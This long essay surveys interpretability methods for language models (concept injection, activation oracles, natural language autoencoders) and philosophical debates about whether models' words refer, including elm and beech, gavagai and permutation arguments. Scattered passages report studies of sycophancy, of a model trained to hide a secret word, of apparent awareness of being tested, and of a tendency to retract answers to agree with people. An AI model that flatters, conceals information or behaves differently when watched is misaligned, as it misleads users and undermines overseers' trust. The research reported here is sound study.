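When the models named the wrong concept, they often said "apple", and their other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete words. If the models had partly identified the concept, their wrong guesses should have been closer to it, such as "lake" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this view, a correct name appears because the vector keeps pushing the model towards the concept while it writes. In Qwen, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer and correct names about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

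They also stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed. At later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often, but at earlier layers, including the one with the most detections, the difference was not significant. Continued injection during the answer therefore can't explain every correct name.

Their controls were closer to the main question than Lindsey's were, and they exposed a bias toward answering yes. At many layers, Qwen answered yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it answered yes more often about itself, it also answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the real question more often than to any of these, so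 it was still detecting some injections. Claude may not share the bias, but if it does, Lindsey's unrelated questions might not have revealed it.

A model's "no" can also be misleading. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, reports that removing the direction that leads Gemma 3 27B to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The model had apparently learned to deny having thoughts. The study also found that detecting and naming depend on largely different parts of the network. A researcher can test naming alone by beginning the model's answer with a statement that it detects a thought and letting the model name the concept.

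Researchers can also test naming by having the model choose from a list. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights during one exchange, then removed it before asking the model which of nine concepts had been injected. They read the answers from a late layer because the signal weakened before the output. With the best of 24 prompts, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Some information about the concept outlasted the injection, although Lederman and Mahowald object that a lasting effect on the answer isn't the same as recognising the concept.

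That dispute matters for introspection, but for a linguist the list of concepts is a bigger problem. "Truth", "cats" and "programming" have so little in common that a model could tell them apart from a crude impression. A list containing "ocean", "lake", "sky" and "desert" would better test what a vector means.

The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. A document arguing that models can introspect raised the probability of a correct "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% in the smaller Qwen model, but in Llama 3.3 70B it lowered overall accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The models in all these studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be more reliable.

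### Decoders that put activations into words

A researcher can also give the activations to a second model trained to describe them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several models to answer questions about activations. The researchers add the activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt. The oracle might then answer "Is this a positive sentiment?" about a film review it has never seen. It was trained on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions and requests to guess the neighbouring words.

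An oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer as any reader would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, decoders' descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the decoder could learn from the input. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on facts that weren't in the input. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, took the activations for a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food or sport. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without the training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. When asked directly, the fine-tuned open models were right over 80% of the time. The facts may not have been fully present in those activations, but the oracles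 usually answered anyway, because their training hadn't taught them to express uncertainty.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found two ways to get more from such answers. In a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to say "No" to everything, but the probability it gave to "Yes" ranked the cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. In another test, oracles had to find a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. The researchers could tell that this filter worked because they knew the words. An oracle with a strong expectation, like Qwen's for "apple", could give the same wrong answer ten times.

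Researchers usually don't know the right description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this problem with a form of back-translation. One copy of the model turns an activation h into an English description, and another turns the description back into an activation, ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between them:

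‖h − ĥ‖²

After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The researchers had another model check the descriptions' claims against the text that Claude Opus 4.6 had been reading. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones. One description of a passage about Korean historical records correctly gave the topic but also named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

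The researchers found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased in open models, even as the descriptions became better at predicting behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that long training could make the descriptions worse for some investigations. A better reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a more accurate description.

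Linguists face the same difficulty in translation tasks. A decoder has to answer in English, whether or not English has a word for what the activations represent. If a model had a single state corresponding to the Nez Perce suffix *o'qa*, a decoder might translate it as "can" in one sentence and "must" in another, as Deal's consultants did. The decoder's answers also depend on its own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained theirs on summaries of texts, so it had practice guessing what a passage was about before it began to describe activations.

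Back-translation doesn't remove these expectations, because the two copies can share them, as the players in Bohnemeyer's guessing game shared knowledge of local crops. A description can therefore lead back to the right activation without explaining what that activation means.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this objection to descriptions that suggest Claude believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions more often for safety tests than for real conversations, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. But a state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would produce the same pattern. Trying the method on a real user's question written in exam format would help separate these possible meanings.

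The best evidence for the descriptions comes from editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and injected the difference into the model. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". So the description had captured something that affected the next line, though the injected difference may also have directly made the word "mouse" more likely.

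### What an ocean vector could stand for

Suppose a model correctly answers "ocean" after researchers inject the vector made from "Tell me about oceans". That answer would fit whether the vector stood for water, vastness, the colour blue, the word "ocean", or some mixture of these.

The subtraction removes only what "oceans" shares with the comparison words. Suppose, as a simplification, that the activations for "oceans" are a sum of parts, one for each property. If a share p of the comparison words involve water, 1 − p of the water part remains in the vector. Fewer than ten of Lindsey's 100 words name something made of water, so more than 90% of that part would remain. Most of the parts for vastness and blue would remain too. Lindsey acknowledges that his vectors may carry meanings he didn't intend.

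Pearson-Vogel and colleagues built their vectors by comparing "Please talk about cats" with "Please talk about anything", so the vectors may represent having a definite topic as well as the topic itself. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with vectors for logical judgments. If the contrasted examples also have different answer labels, the vector can capture a preference for one label, so the paper recommends testing the vector on a different rule.

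More closely matched prompts would separate the candidates for "ocean". The table shows what should remain after each subtraction.

| Vector | Water | Vastness | Blue | The word "ocean" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "oceans" minus 100 mixed words | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "oceans" minus "lakes" | no | yes | no | yes |
| "oceans" minus "skies" | yes | no | no | yes |
| "wet sand" minus "dry sand" | yes | no | no | no |
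| "deserts" minus "sandpits" | no | yes | no | no |
| "sapphires" minus "rubies" | no | no | yes | no |
| *Ocean's Eleven* minus *The Italian Job* | no | no | no | yes |

Each pair also differs in ways the table leaves out. For example, sandpits, unlike deserts, suggest children. The researcher should therefore average over several pairs for each property, such as wet and dry towels as well as wet and dry sand.

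The researcher can then inject these vectors at equal size and ask the model to name the concept. Suppose the model answers "ocean" in 50% of trials with a vector that contains all four parts, and in 40% with one that contains only water. The answer "ocean" then favours the full mixture over water alone by only 5 to 4. It would be much better evidence for the full mixture if the water vector almost never produced it.

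Follow-up questions such as "Is it wet?" don't help once the model has said "ocean", because anyone who knows what an ocean is can answer them. It is better to inject the vector during unrelated sentences and measure how the probabilities of the next word change:

- "The jar was full of": does "water" gain on "sand"?
- "Their house was": does "enormous" gain on "tiny"?
- "She painted the door": does "blue" gain on "red"?
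- "My favourite singer is Frank": does "Ocean" gain on "Sinatra"?

A vector for water alone should mainly affect the jar. A vector for the word alone should mainly affect the singer, although it probably also includes some of the word's associations. The full mixture should affect all four. Random vectors of the same size would show how much any disturbance changes the probabilities.

The researcher can also remove one part from the original vector. If u is the water vector scaled to length 1, then

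v′ = v − (v·u)u

has nothing left in that direction. If the model still answers "ocean" as often when the researcher injects v′, the name didn't depend on that direction. It might still depend on water, because the model could represent water in other directions too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that very different vectors, including some at right angles to each other, could have the same effect on behaviour. These tests therefore show what a vector does when it is added, which is weaker than showing that the model uses that particular vector to represent oceans.

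They also don't show what the word "ocean" means to the model. To learn that, the researcher would have to return to judgments about cases, such as a vast sea of liquid methane on another planet or a small pond of blue salt water. Suppose the model normally calls the methane sea an ocean, but stops when the researcher removes the vastness direction from its activations. If it still says the sea is liquid and answers unrelated questions normally, then vastness probably helps determine what it calls an ocean.

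## Elm and beech: reference that the speaker's own responses do not fix

Judgments about methane seas and salt ponds can show what a model counts as an ocean, but they can't by themselves show what the word "ocean" refers to. The same is true of people. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Many English speakers know that elms and beeches are trees but can't tell them apart. Putnam argued in 1975 that their word "elm" still refers to elms and their word "beech" to beeches.

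In *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply the example to language models and support Putnam's claim with a test. If Rosa points to an elm and says "This is a beech", her statement is false, but it would be true if her "beech" covered both kinds of tree.

The argument has four steps:

1. Rosa associates the same information with "elm" and "beech", and would sort any tree the same way under both words.
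2. Her "elm" refers to elms, and her "beech" refers to beeches.
3. If her information and her sorting fixed what her words refer to, two words that matched in both respects would refer to the same trees.
4. So something else must help to fix what her words refer to.

Let k(w) be the information a speaker associates with a word w and how the speaker sorts things under it, and let r(w) be what w refers to. If r depended only on k, then k(elm) = k(beech) would imply r(elm) = r(beech), which contradicts step 2.

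In Putnam's explanation, Rosa's "elm" refers to elms because she got the word from English speakers, who have long used it for elms, and because she defers to experts about which trees it refers to. Philosophers call this kind of view externalism, because it holds that things outside a speaker's mind help to fix what their words refer to.

The first step is open to question, because Rosa does know one difference: experts call elms "elms" and beeches "beeches". Koch notes in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that some philosophers still think a description in the speaker's mind fixes reference, and a description like this one would distinguish the two words. But even if those philosophers are right, a linguist would have to ask an expert which trees fit the description, so the consequence for elicitation is the same.

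### What a complete set of judgments would miss

Suppose a linguist shows Rosa photographs of 50 elms and 50 beeches, and she accepts both words for all 100. The definition "tree of roughly this kind" fits every answer she gives. It may describe her concept very well, but it gets the reference of both words wrong, and showing her another thousand photographs wouldn't correct it. The fieldworker's principle that a sentence is true in any context where speakers accept it also fails here, because it assumes that speakers can tell what the context contains.

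A field linguist would look for a forester, but Rosa can still help. The linguist could find out whether she defers to experts by asking what she would do if a forester told her that the tree in the picture wasn't an elm. If she would take back her answer, she treats the forester's use of the word as better than her own. If she would say that she uses the word differently, she may have a private meaning. The linguist can learn from her reply whom to ask next, but not which trees are elms.

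Sometimes even experts' answers don't settle what a word refers to. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that looks exactly like ours but has a different liquid, XYZ, in its rivers. Before anyone knew chemistry, the most knowledgeable speakers on both planets would have given the same answers to every question about "water". Yet on Putnam's view the word already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

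Now suppose that developers on each planet train a language model on texts from before the discovery, and that the texts are identical. If the developers also start from the same random weights, the two models will be identical, with the same answers, string probabilities and activations. A researcher could probe and patch both models without finding any difference. Access to a model's internals helps greatly in studying its concepts, but it can't show whether the two models' words refer to different things.

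### How a model's words might inherit their reference

Mandelkern and Linzen think the words in a model's output may refer for the same reason that Rosa's do. They imagine Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a single sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, although the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because it leads back to him through other people's use of it. If ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence, the trail wouldn't refer to anyone, because it would have no such link.

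Suppose a model learns from the sentence that Luke read. A sceptic will object that the model receives only strings of symbols, which can't by themselves determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the symbols have a history, because people wrote them to refer to things. Luke doesn't know that history either, so the question is whether the model has joined the community of speakers as Luke has. Mandelkern and Linzen take its fairly ordinary use of language as some evidence that it has, but they don't claim to have proved it.

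They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, which makes it hard to insist that reference requires seeing or touching things. But Izzy is human and presumably means something by the messages, whereas sceptics doubt that models mean anything by their output.

Koch tries to answer that doubt for names, starting from Saul Kripke's account of them. On that account, somebody gives a person a name and other speakers pass it on, each of whom must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to use it for a pet aardvark has started a new name. Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they don't need any. The intention keeps a name's use continuous, and training does the same for a model by fitting it to the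 way its texts use words. After that, a name keeps its reference unless the speaker decides to use it differently, which a system without intentions can't do. Koch extends the argument to words for kinds of thing, including "elm tree", "water" and "money".

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, disputes Koch's premise that models use words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Some of those texts describe a beach ball that the speaker can see, and others are apologies. A model without vision can't see the ball, and on Koch's assumptions it can't apologise. This isn't a strong objection to the claim that a model's words refer, since blind people can refer to beach balls.

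The odd vocabulary in reasoning traces, such as GPT-5's "marinade", is a harder case for Koch because it suggests that a word's use can drift during training without anyone intending it. Koch's mechanism is still plausible for "elm" in an ordinary answer, but we can't assume it holds for every word a model writes.

### Water and oxygen

Ostertag's 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history can't by itself fix its reference. To explain why something happened, we normally have to say why it happened rather than something else. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since there was no XYZ around when people on Earth used the word. But it can't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen.

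Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously solve the problem, because chemists also use "water" in the presence of oxygen. They don't reserve the word for pure H₂O either, since they use it when they ask for a glass of drinking water, and even in the laboratory what they count as water depends on the experiment. The same difficulty arises for "elm". The history of the word's use separates elms from beeches, but every elm in that history was also a tree and had bark. Quine's *gavagai* raises a similar problem.

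Ostertag is right that history alone isn't enough to settle what a word refers to. It's less clear that this is a problem for models in particular, because the puzzle about oxygen also arose for the first people who said "water". Whatever solved it for them did so long before models existed, and a model only has to take over a word whose reference people have already settled. Ostertag would answer that taking over a word requires an intention to use it as others do, as Kripke thought. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but doubts that either is true.

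### Does a model need intentions?

Green thinks Koch gave up on intentions too quickly by considering only explicit ones. Most intentions are implicit, like those that guide us when we walk or eat. If a speaker told us she had no intention at all of referring to anyone when she said "Barack Obama", we would doubt that she had referred to him. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have implicit intentions, but warn against asking more of models than of children, who refer to things without a clear idea of a speech community.

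*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives the strongest denial that a model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye first argue that words need intentions to have meaning. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone who can see it assumes she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that Sita has said something false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant.

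They then argue that models lack even implicit intentions. Software splits a model's input into tokens according to how often strings of letters occur, so the tokens often don't match meaningful words. The model receives the same vector for "bat" whether the text is about animals or cricket. It is also trained to predict tokens, not to communicate.

The point about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the network. In later layers, the activations for a word also depend on the words around it. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an older language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses.

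Activation patching could take this further. While a model is writing about a bat in a cave, a researcher could replace the activations at "bat" with those from a story about cricket and see whether the model starts writing about innings and wickets. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, and a successful patch would be evidence of something like that connection. They would probably reply that the model's internal state still isn't *about* bats, because we could interpret a set of vectors in endless ways. But the same is true of a pattern of firing neurons, so they need to explain what makes the human state different.

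Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments looks weaker against externalists. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model would learn the same weights from them, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept this. The two Twin Earth models also have the same weights, and the externalist still holds that their words refer to different liquids.

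### Words that refer and people who refer

Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models* gives linguists a further reason to doubt the whole debate. They point out that Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are all names and words for natural kinds. It's hard to say what "democracy" would lead back to, or where "here" is when a model writes it. More fundamentally, they hold that people, rather than words, refer, and that models lack the mental structures that enable people to do so.

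They also ask whether we would care what a model wrote if it had trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell sentences. They mean this as an objection, but it seems to support Mandelkern and Linzen, who would also deny that the model's words referred to anything, because nobody had used the trails to refer.

Baggio and Murphy still want to call a model's statements true or false. Otherwise, nobody could say that a model's biography of Peano contained errors. They propose that a model's text can be *about* Peano or electrons without referring to them. The text has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it.

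Green requires less of the speaker and so reaches a more generous conclusion. If Green says the Swahili sentence *Mbwa anabweka* without knowing that it means a dog is barking, the words still have their ordinary meaning, as long as Green treats it as a sentence with a noun and a verb. Dust that settled in the shape of those letters wouldn't contain any words. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their words also have their ordinary meaning, including "democracy" as well as "Peano". The requirement may be too weak for whole sentences, though, since a program that put random nouns into correct sentence patterns would also be sensitive to grammar.

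Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, suggests that a name gets its reference mainly from the chain of speakers who passed it on, while a colour word gets it more from the structure of the model's internal representations. If so, a researcher who finds that a model applies "green" to some blue colour chips may have learned something about what the word refers to for that model, but a model's mistakes about Peano would not show that its "Peano" refers to someone else.

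### Names that a model invents

A name that a model has just made up can't get its reference from earlier uses of that name. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, served on the Committee of Public Safety in revolutionary France, and was executed when the Terror ended. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which nobody could have referred to before because they didn't exist.

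If models have no intentions of their own, people must supply the reference of the models' words. Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways people could do this and give a counterexample to each.

| Possible source of the reference | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| People who rated answers during training | Models without this training could probably invent names as well |
| The model's developers | One team builds a model to measure sentence probabilities and another builds the same model as a chatbot; it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred |
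| The user who wrote the prompt | A program that generates random prompts might produce this one by chance |
| The reader | A frog that croaks something like "rain" before wet days would inform its hearers, but it wouldn't be using an English word |

They find a simpler solution in interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if assuming them explains its behaviour well enough. A model with intentions could name things as people do, and they count this as some evidence that models have intentions. They acknowledge that one could instead deny that the invented names mean anything. Koch allows a third possibility, that a model could introduce a name by description, so that the name refers to whoever fits the description.

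A linguist should first ask whether the name picks out anyone in particular. Louis Saint-Just sat on the Committee of Public Safety with Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. To tell which of them the name refers to, the linguist could run many separate continuations from just after the model's description, asking in each whether Marion Starlight was born in Arras, as Robespierre was. If the answer is always yes, that is evidence for Robespierre over Saint-Just. If the answers vary, the name may not have referred to anyone in particular when the model wrote it. For an invented name, unlike "elm", nearly all the evidence comes from the model's own responses and activations.

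### Reporting a mismatch

Suppose a researcher shows a vision-language model photographs of elms and beeches, some taken on city streets and others in woods, and asks whether each tree is an elm. A botanist has confirmed the species of every tree.

| Tree in the photograph | Is it an elm? | Model answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Elm on a street | yes | 97% |
| Elm in a wood | yes | 22% |
| Beech on a street | no | 88% |
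| Beech in a wood | no | 5% |

Moving a tree from the wood to the street raises the share of "yes" answers by an average of 79 percentage points, while changing a beech to an elm raises it by only 13. The model evidently relies mostly on the setting. With equal numbers of photographs for each combination of tree and setting, it would be right 56.5% of the time. But in a collection where nine in ten elms stood on streets and nine in ten beeches in woods, it would be right about 88% of the time, and its reliance on the setting might go unnoticed.

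The researcher should check in separate conversations whether the model can describe the leaves correctly. If it can, and can also define "elm", its mistake comes from misapplying the concept rather than from poor vision. The models in the Potemkin study also misapplied concepts they could define.

These results belong in the report whichever view of reference is right. The views differ on how to interpret the model's sentence when it is shown a beech and writes "This is an elm".

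| View | What "elm" refers to | What to report besides the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| The word inherits its reference (Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch) | elms | The statement is false, and the model's concept doesn't match its word |
| The word keeps its ordinary meaning (Green) | elms | The sentence is false, whether or not the model has asserted anything |
| History isn't enough without intentions (Ostertag) | undecided | The reference is open until we know whether models have the intentions or can do without them |
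| Models lack the necessary intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | nothing | The output has no meaning, but readers who take it as English will form a false belief |
| People refer and words don't (Baggio and Murphy) | nothing | The output is about elms, and English speakers would judge it false |

None of these views supports the conclusion that "elm" refers to street trees when this model uses it. Drawing that conclusion would confuse the model's concept with the word's reference. Someone who decided that Rosa's "elm" also refers to beeches would make the same mistake.

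Some people think reference requires an intention to follow other speakers, so the researcher should also report whether the model defers to experts. After the model calls a beech an elm, the researcher can tell it that a botanist identified the tree as a beech. The model might retract its answer only because it tends to agree with people, so the researcher should also try attributing the correction to a passer-by who knows nothing about trees. If the model retracts its answer in 94% of conversations that cite the botanist and 35% of those that cite the passer-by, it probably treats expert use as a standard for its own.

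A model's use of a word can also depart only so far from the public meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen consider the possibility that a speaker must make at least some of the usual inferences to refer with a word, such as that an elm is a tree. The model in this example could still meet that requirement. If it also wrote that elms have fins and live in rivers, the researcher would have reason to doubt that it was using the English word "elm".

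## Gavagai: rival interpretations that agree on all the evidence

A forester can point out to Rosa which trees are elms, but pointing to an elm also means pointing to a part of it, so this can't show that "elm" applies to whole trees rather than their parts. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem with his invented word *gavagai*.

Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language without a contact language or any earlier records. A rabbit runs by, and a speaker says "Gavagai". After working out the words for "yes" and "no", the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in one scene after another. The speaker says yes to rabbits of every colour and no to an owl, so the linguist writes down "rabbit".

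The same answers would fit "undetached rabbit part", which applies to ears, feet and anything else still attached to a rabbit, and "rabbit stage", which applies to a rabbit as it is at one instant. Whenever a rabbit is in view, a rabbit part and a rabbit stage are too, so no scene is a discriminating context for these meanings. Quine (1960) concluded in *Word and Object* that translation is indeterminate even about which objects a word is true of.

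People often cite Quine for a different problem, that any single scene fits endlessly many meanings. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014) shows that a learner can find the right meaning in a finite time, even with infinitely many rivals, if some are more plausible than others and each of them sometimes fails to fit the scene. For example, suppose "animal on grass" fits 90% of the scenes in which a child hears "rabbit", independently each time. The chance that it fits all of the first 44 scenes is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. "Undetached rabbit part" fits 100% of the scenes, so seeing more of them can't rule it out.

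Every answer a speaker gives is equally probable whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", so the answers don't change the linguist's initial odds between the two. In practice, those odds heavily favour "rabbit". Quine agreed that linguists assume a speaker is "enough like us to have a brief general term for rabbits", and he thought this was a sensible working assumption, though one that no observation could confirm.

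### Asking about sameness and number

A fieldworker would try to tell the candidate meanings apart by asking about more than whether a rabbit is present. They could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this *gavagai* is the same as that one. The answer should be yes if *gavagai* means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". Asking how many *gavagai* there are should also work, since one rabbit has many parts.

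Quine answers that the test assumes a translation of the word for "same" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*). That word might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". A linguist can change the translation of the word for "one" in a similar way.

| Question | Rabbits, ordinary "same" and "one" | Rabbit parts, ordinary "same" and "one" | Rabbit parts, "same" and "one" retranslated |
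|---|---|---|---|
| An ear and a foot of one rabbit: the same *gavagai*? | yes | no | yes |
| The ears of two different rabbits: the same *gavagai*? | no | no | no |
| A single rabbit: just one *gavagai*? | yes | no | yes |

The questions rule out the middle column but can't distinguish between the outer two, which translate several words differently yet give the same answers. If "gavagai" is taken to mean a rabbit stage, the retranslated word would mean "is a stage of the same rabbit as", so pointing to a rabbit in the morning and again in the evening wouldn't help the fieldworker decide between the interpretations.

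More questions make the retranslation harder to maintain. Suppose the fieldworker points to the left and right ears of one rabbit and asks whether this ear is the same as that ear. The speaker says no. If "same" always meant "belongs to the same rabbit as", the answer should have been yes. A defender of Quine must let the meaning of "same" depend on the noun, so that "the same ear" means "part of the same ear". The philosophers Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard think that some such adjustment will always be available, however odd the result. The oddness gives a working linguist a good reason to prefer "rabbit", but Quine's question is whether it also makes "rabbit" correct.

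### White rabbits and rabbit ears

Gareth Evans replied to Quine in 1975 by asking how a word for rabbit parts would combine with other words. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2007) presents Evans's objection as a choice between three meanings for "white", all of which fail. The test case is a brown rabbit with one white foot, which speakers would not call a white rabbit.

- If "white" applies to all white things, the foot is both white and a rabbit part, so "white rabbit" wrongly applies.
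- If "white" applies to the parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" comes out right but "white house" comes out wrong.
- If "white" applies to the parts of any white thing, houses are fine again. But the foot is itself a white thing, so its toes are white rabbit parts, and "white rabbit" wrongly applies once more.

Jerry Fodor's 1993 objection uses two nouns. If "rabbit" applied to undetached parts of rabbits and "ear" to parts of ears, both words would apply to a rabbit's ear. "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" should then be true, but speakers would say it is false.

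Quine's defender can respond by changing the rule for combining words. On the ordinary rule, a thing is F and G if it is on the list of F things and also on the list of G things. The new rule would be:

x satisfies "F and G" if x is part of some whole that is both F and G

The white foot belongs to a brown rabbit. No whole that includes the foot is both white and a rabbit, so "white rabbit" no longer applies to the foot. Nothing is both a rabbit and an ear, so Fodor's sentence is false again.

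However, the lists of rabbit parts and ear parts overlap, so the new rule also has to take into account which wholes the parts come from. If whole rabbits have to be part of what the word contributes to every sentence, a critic can reasonably say that the word still means "rabbit". Williams raises a similar doubt about a proposal by Wolfgang Schwarz, in which the words may really apply to sets of parts.

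Interpreting "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" is easier to defend. Evans thought this interpretation would have trouble with tense, since an instantaneous stage can't have been running earlier. But some philosophers independently hold that ordinary objects are stages, and that a stage "was running" if an earlier stage linked to it was running. Williams builds on their work to give detailed rules for a fragment of English with tense and words like "possibly". He doesn't believe anyone can prove that such rules preserve the truth value of every sentence, and Evans conceded that he had refuted only the versions he tried.

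### The permutation argument

A different argument for indeterminacy does have a proof. It uses a one-to-one mapping, also called a permutation or proxy function, to reassign the reference of every name and predicate at once. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, notes that Quine came to rely almost entirely on this argument. The step from rabbits to rabbit parts isn't one-to-one, because each rabbit has many parts, which is why "same" and "one" needed adjusting.

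Suppose a world contains only three objects: a rabbit called Pip, a fox called Rusty, and a hill called Tor. Rusty is chasing Pip. Let the mapping f send Pip to Rusty, Rusty to Tor, and Tor to Pip. We can use f to reinterpret the language, so that each name refers to the image of its old referent and each predicate applies to the images of the things it used to apply to.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
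|---|---|---|
| "Pip" | Pip | Rusty |
| "Rusty" | Rusty | Tor |
| "Tor" | Tor | Pip |
| "is a rabbit" | {Pip} | {Rusty} |
| "is an animal" | {Pip, Rusty} | {Rusty, Tor} |
| "chases" | {(Rusty, Pip)} | {(Tor, Rusty)} |

"Pip is a rabbit" is true on the ordinary interpretation because Pip is in {Pip}, and on the permuted one because Rusty is in {Rusty}. "Tor is an animal" is false on both, since Tor isn't in {Pip, Rusty} and Pip isn't in {Rusty, Tor}. "Rusty chases Pip" is true on both, because the permuted "chases" applies to the pair (Tor, Rusty). "There is exactly one rabbit" is also true on both, without reinterpreting "one".

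To see that this works for every sentence, let I be the ordinary interpretation and I* the permuted one. For any name a and predicate F,

I*(a) = f(I(a)) and I*(F) = { f(x) : x is in I(F) }

If I(a) is in I(F), then f(I(a)) is in I*(F) by definition. Conversely, suppose f(I(a)) is in I*(F). Then it equals f(x) for some x in I(F). Because f is one-to-one, I(a) must be that x, so I(a) is in I(F). Therefore

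I*(a) is in I*(F) exactly when I(a) is in I(F)

The same reasoning applies to "chases" and other relations, with pairs of objects instead of single objects. It also applies to "is the same as", because f(x) = f(y) only when x = y. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. Sentences with "something" and "everything" also keep theirs, because an object fits a description under I exactly when its image fits the same description under I*, and every object is the image of exactly one object.

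Three objects allow six permutations, one of which leaves everything in place. Ten objects allow 3,628,800.

So far the proof covers only one state of the world, but speakers' verdicts change with the situation. Nimtz shows how to extend it by applying the mapping in every possible situation. Suppose Rusty falls asleep. "Rusty is asleep" becomes true, so on the permuted interpretation "is asleep" must now apply to the hill, as it does in exactly those situations where the fox is asleep. The two interpretations then agree on every sentence in every situation, real or imagined. A fieldworker who relied on truth-value judgments could therefore never tell them apart, even with a perfectly reliable consultant.

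This conclusion is hard to accept. Nimtz argues that if Quine is right, nothing makes a remark about Gene Kelly's dancing a remark about Gene Kelly rather than Mount Everest, and the same goes for the thought behind it. Some critics add that the thesis can't be stated, since its own words would have no definite reference. *Does the indeterminacy of reference rest on a mistake? (2025)* defends the thesis against this charge, arguing that the critics have misdescribed it.

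### Missing evidence and missing facts

Most rival interpretations in semantic fieldwork are cases of underdetermination, which more evidence could settle. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, mention an image classifier that labelled pictures "wolf" because of snow in the background. Testing it on photographs of wolves on grass and dogs in snow would reveal this. Even if nobody had such photographs, there would still be a fact about how the classifier sorted its pictures.

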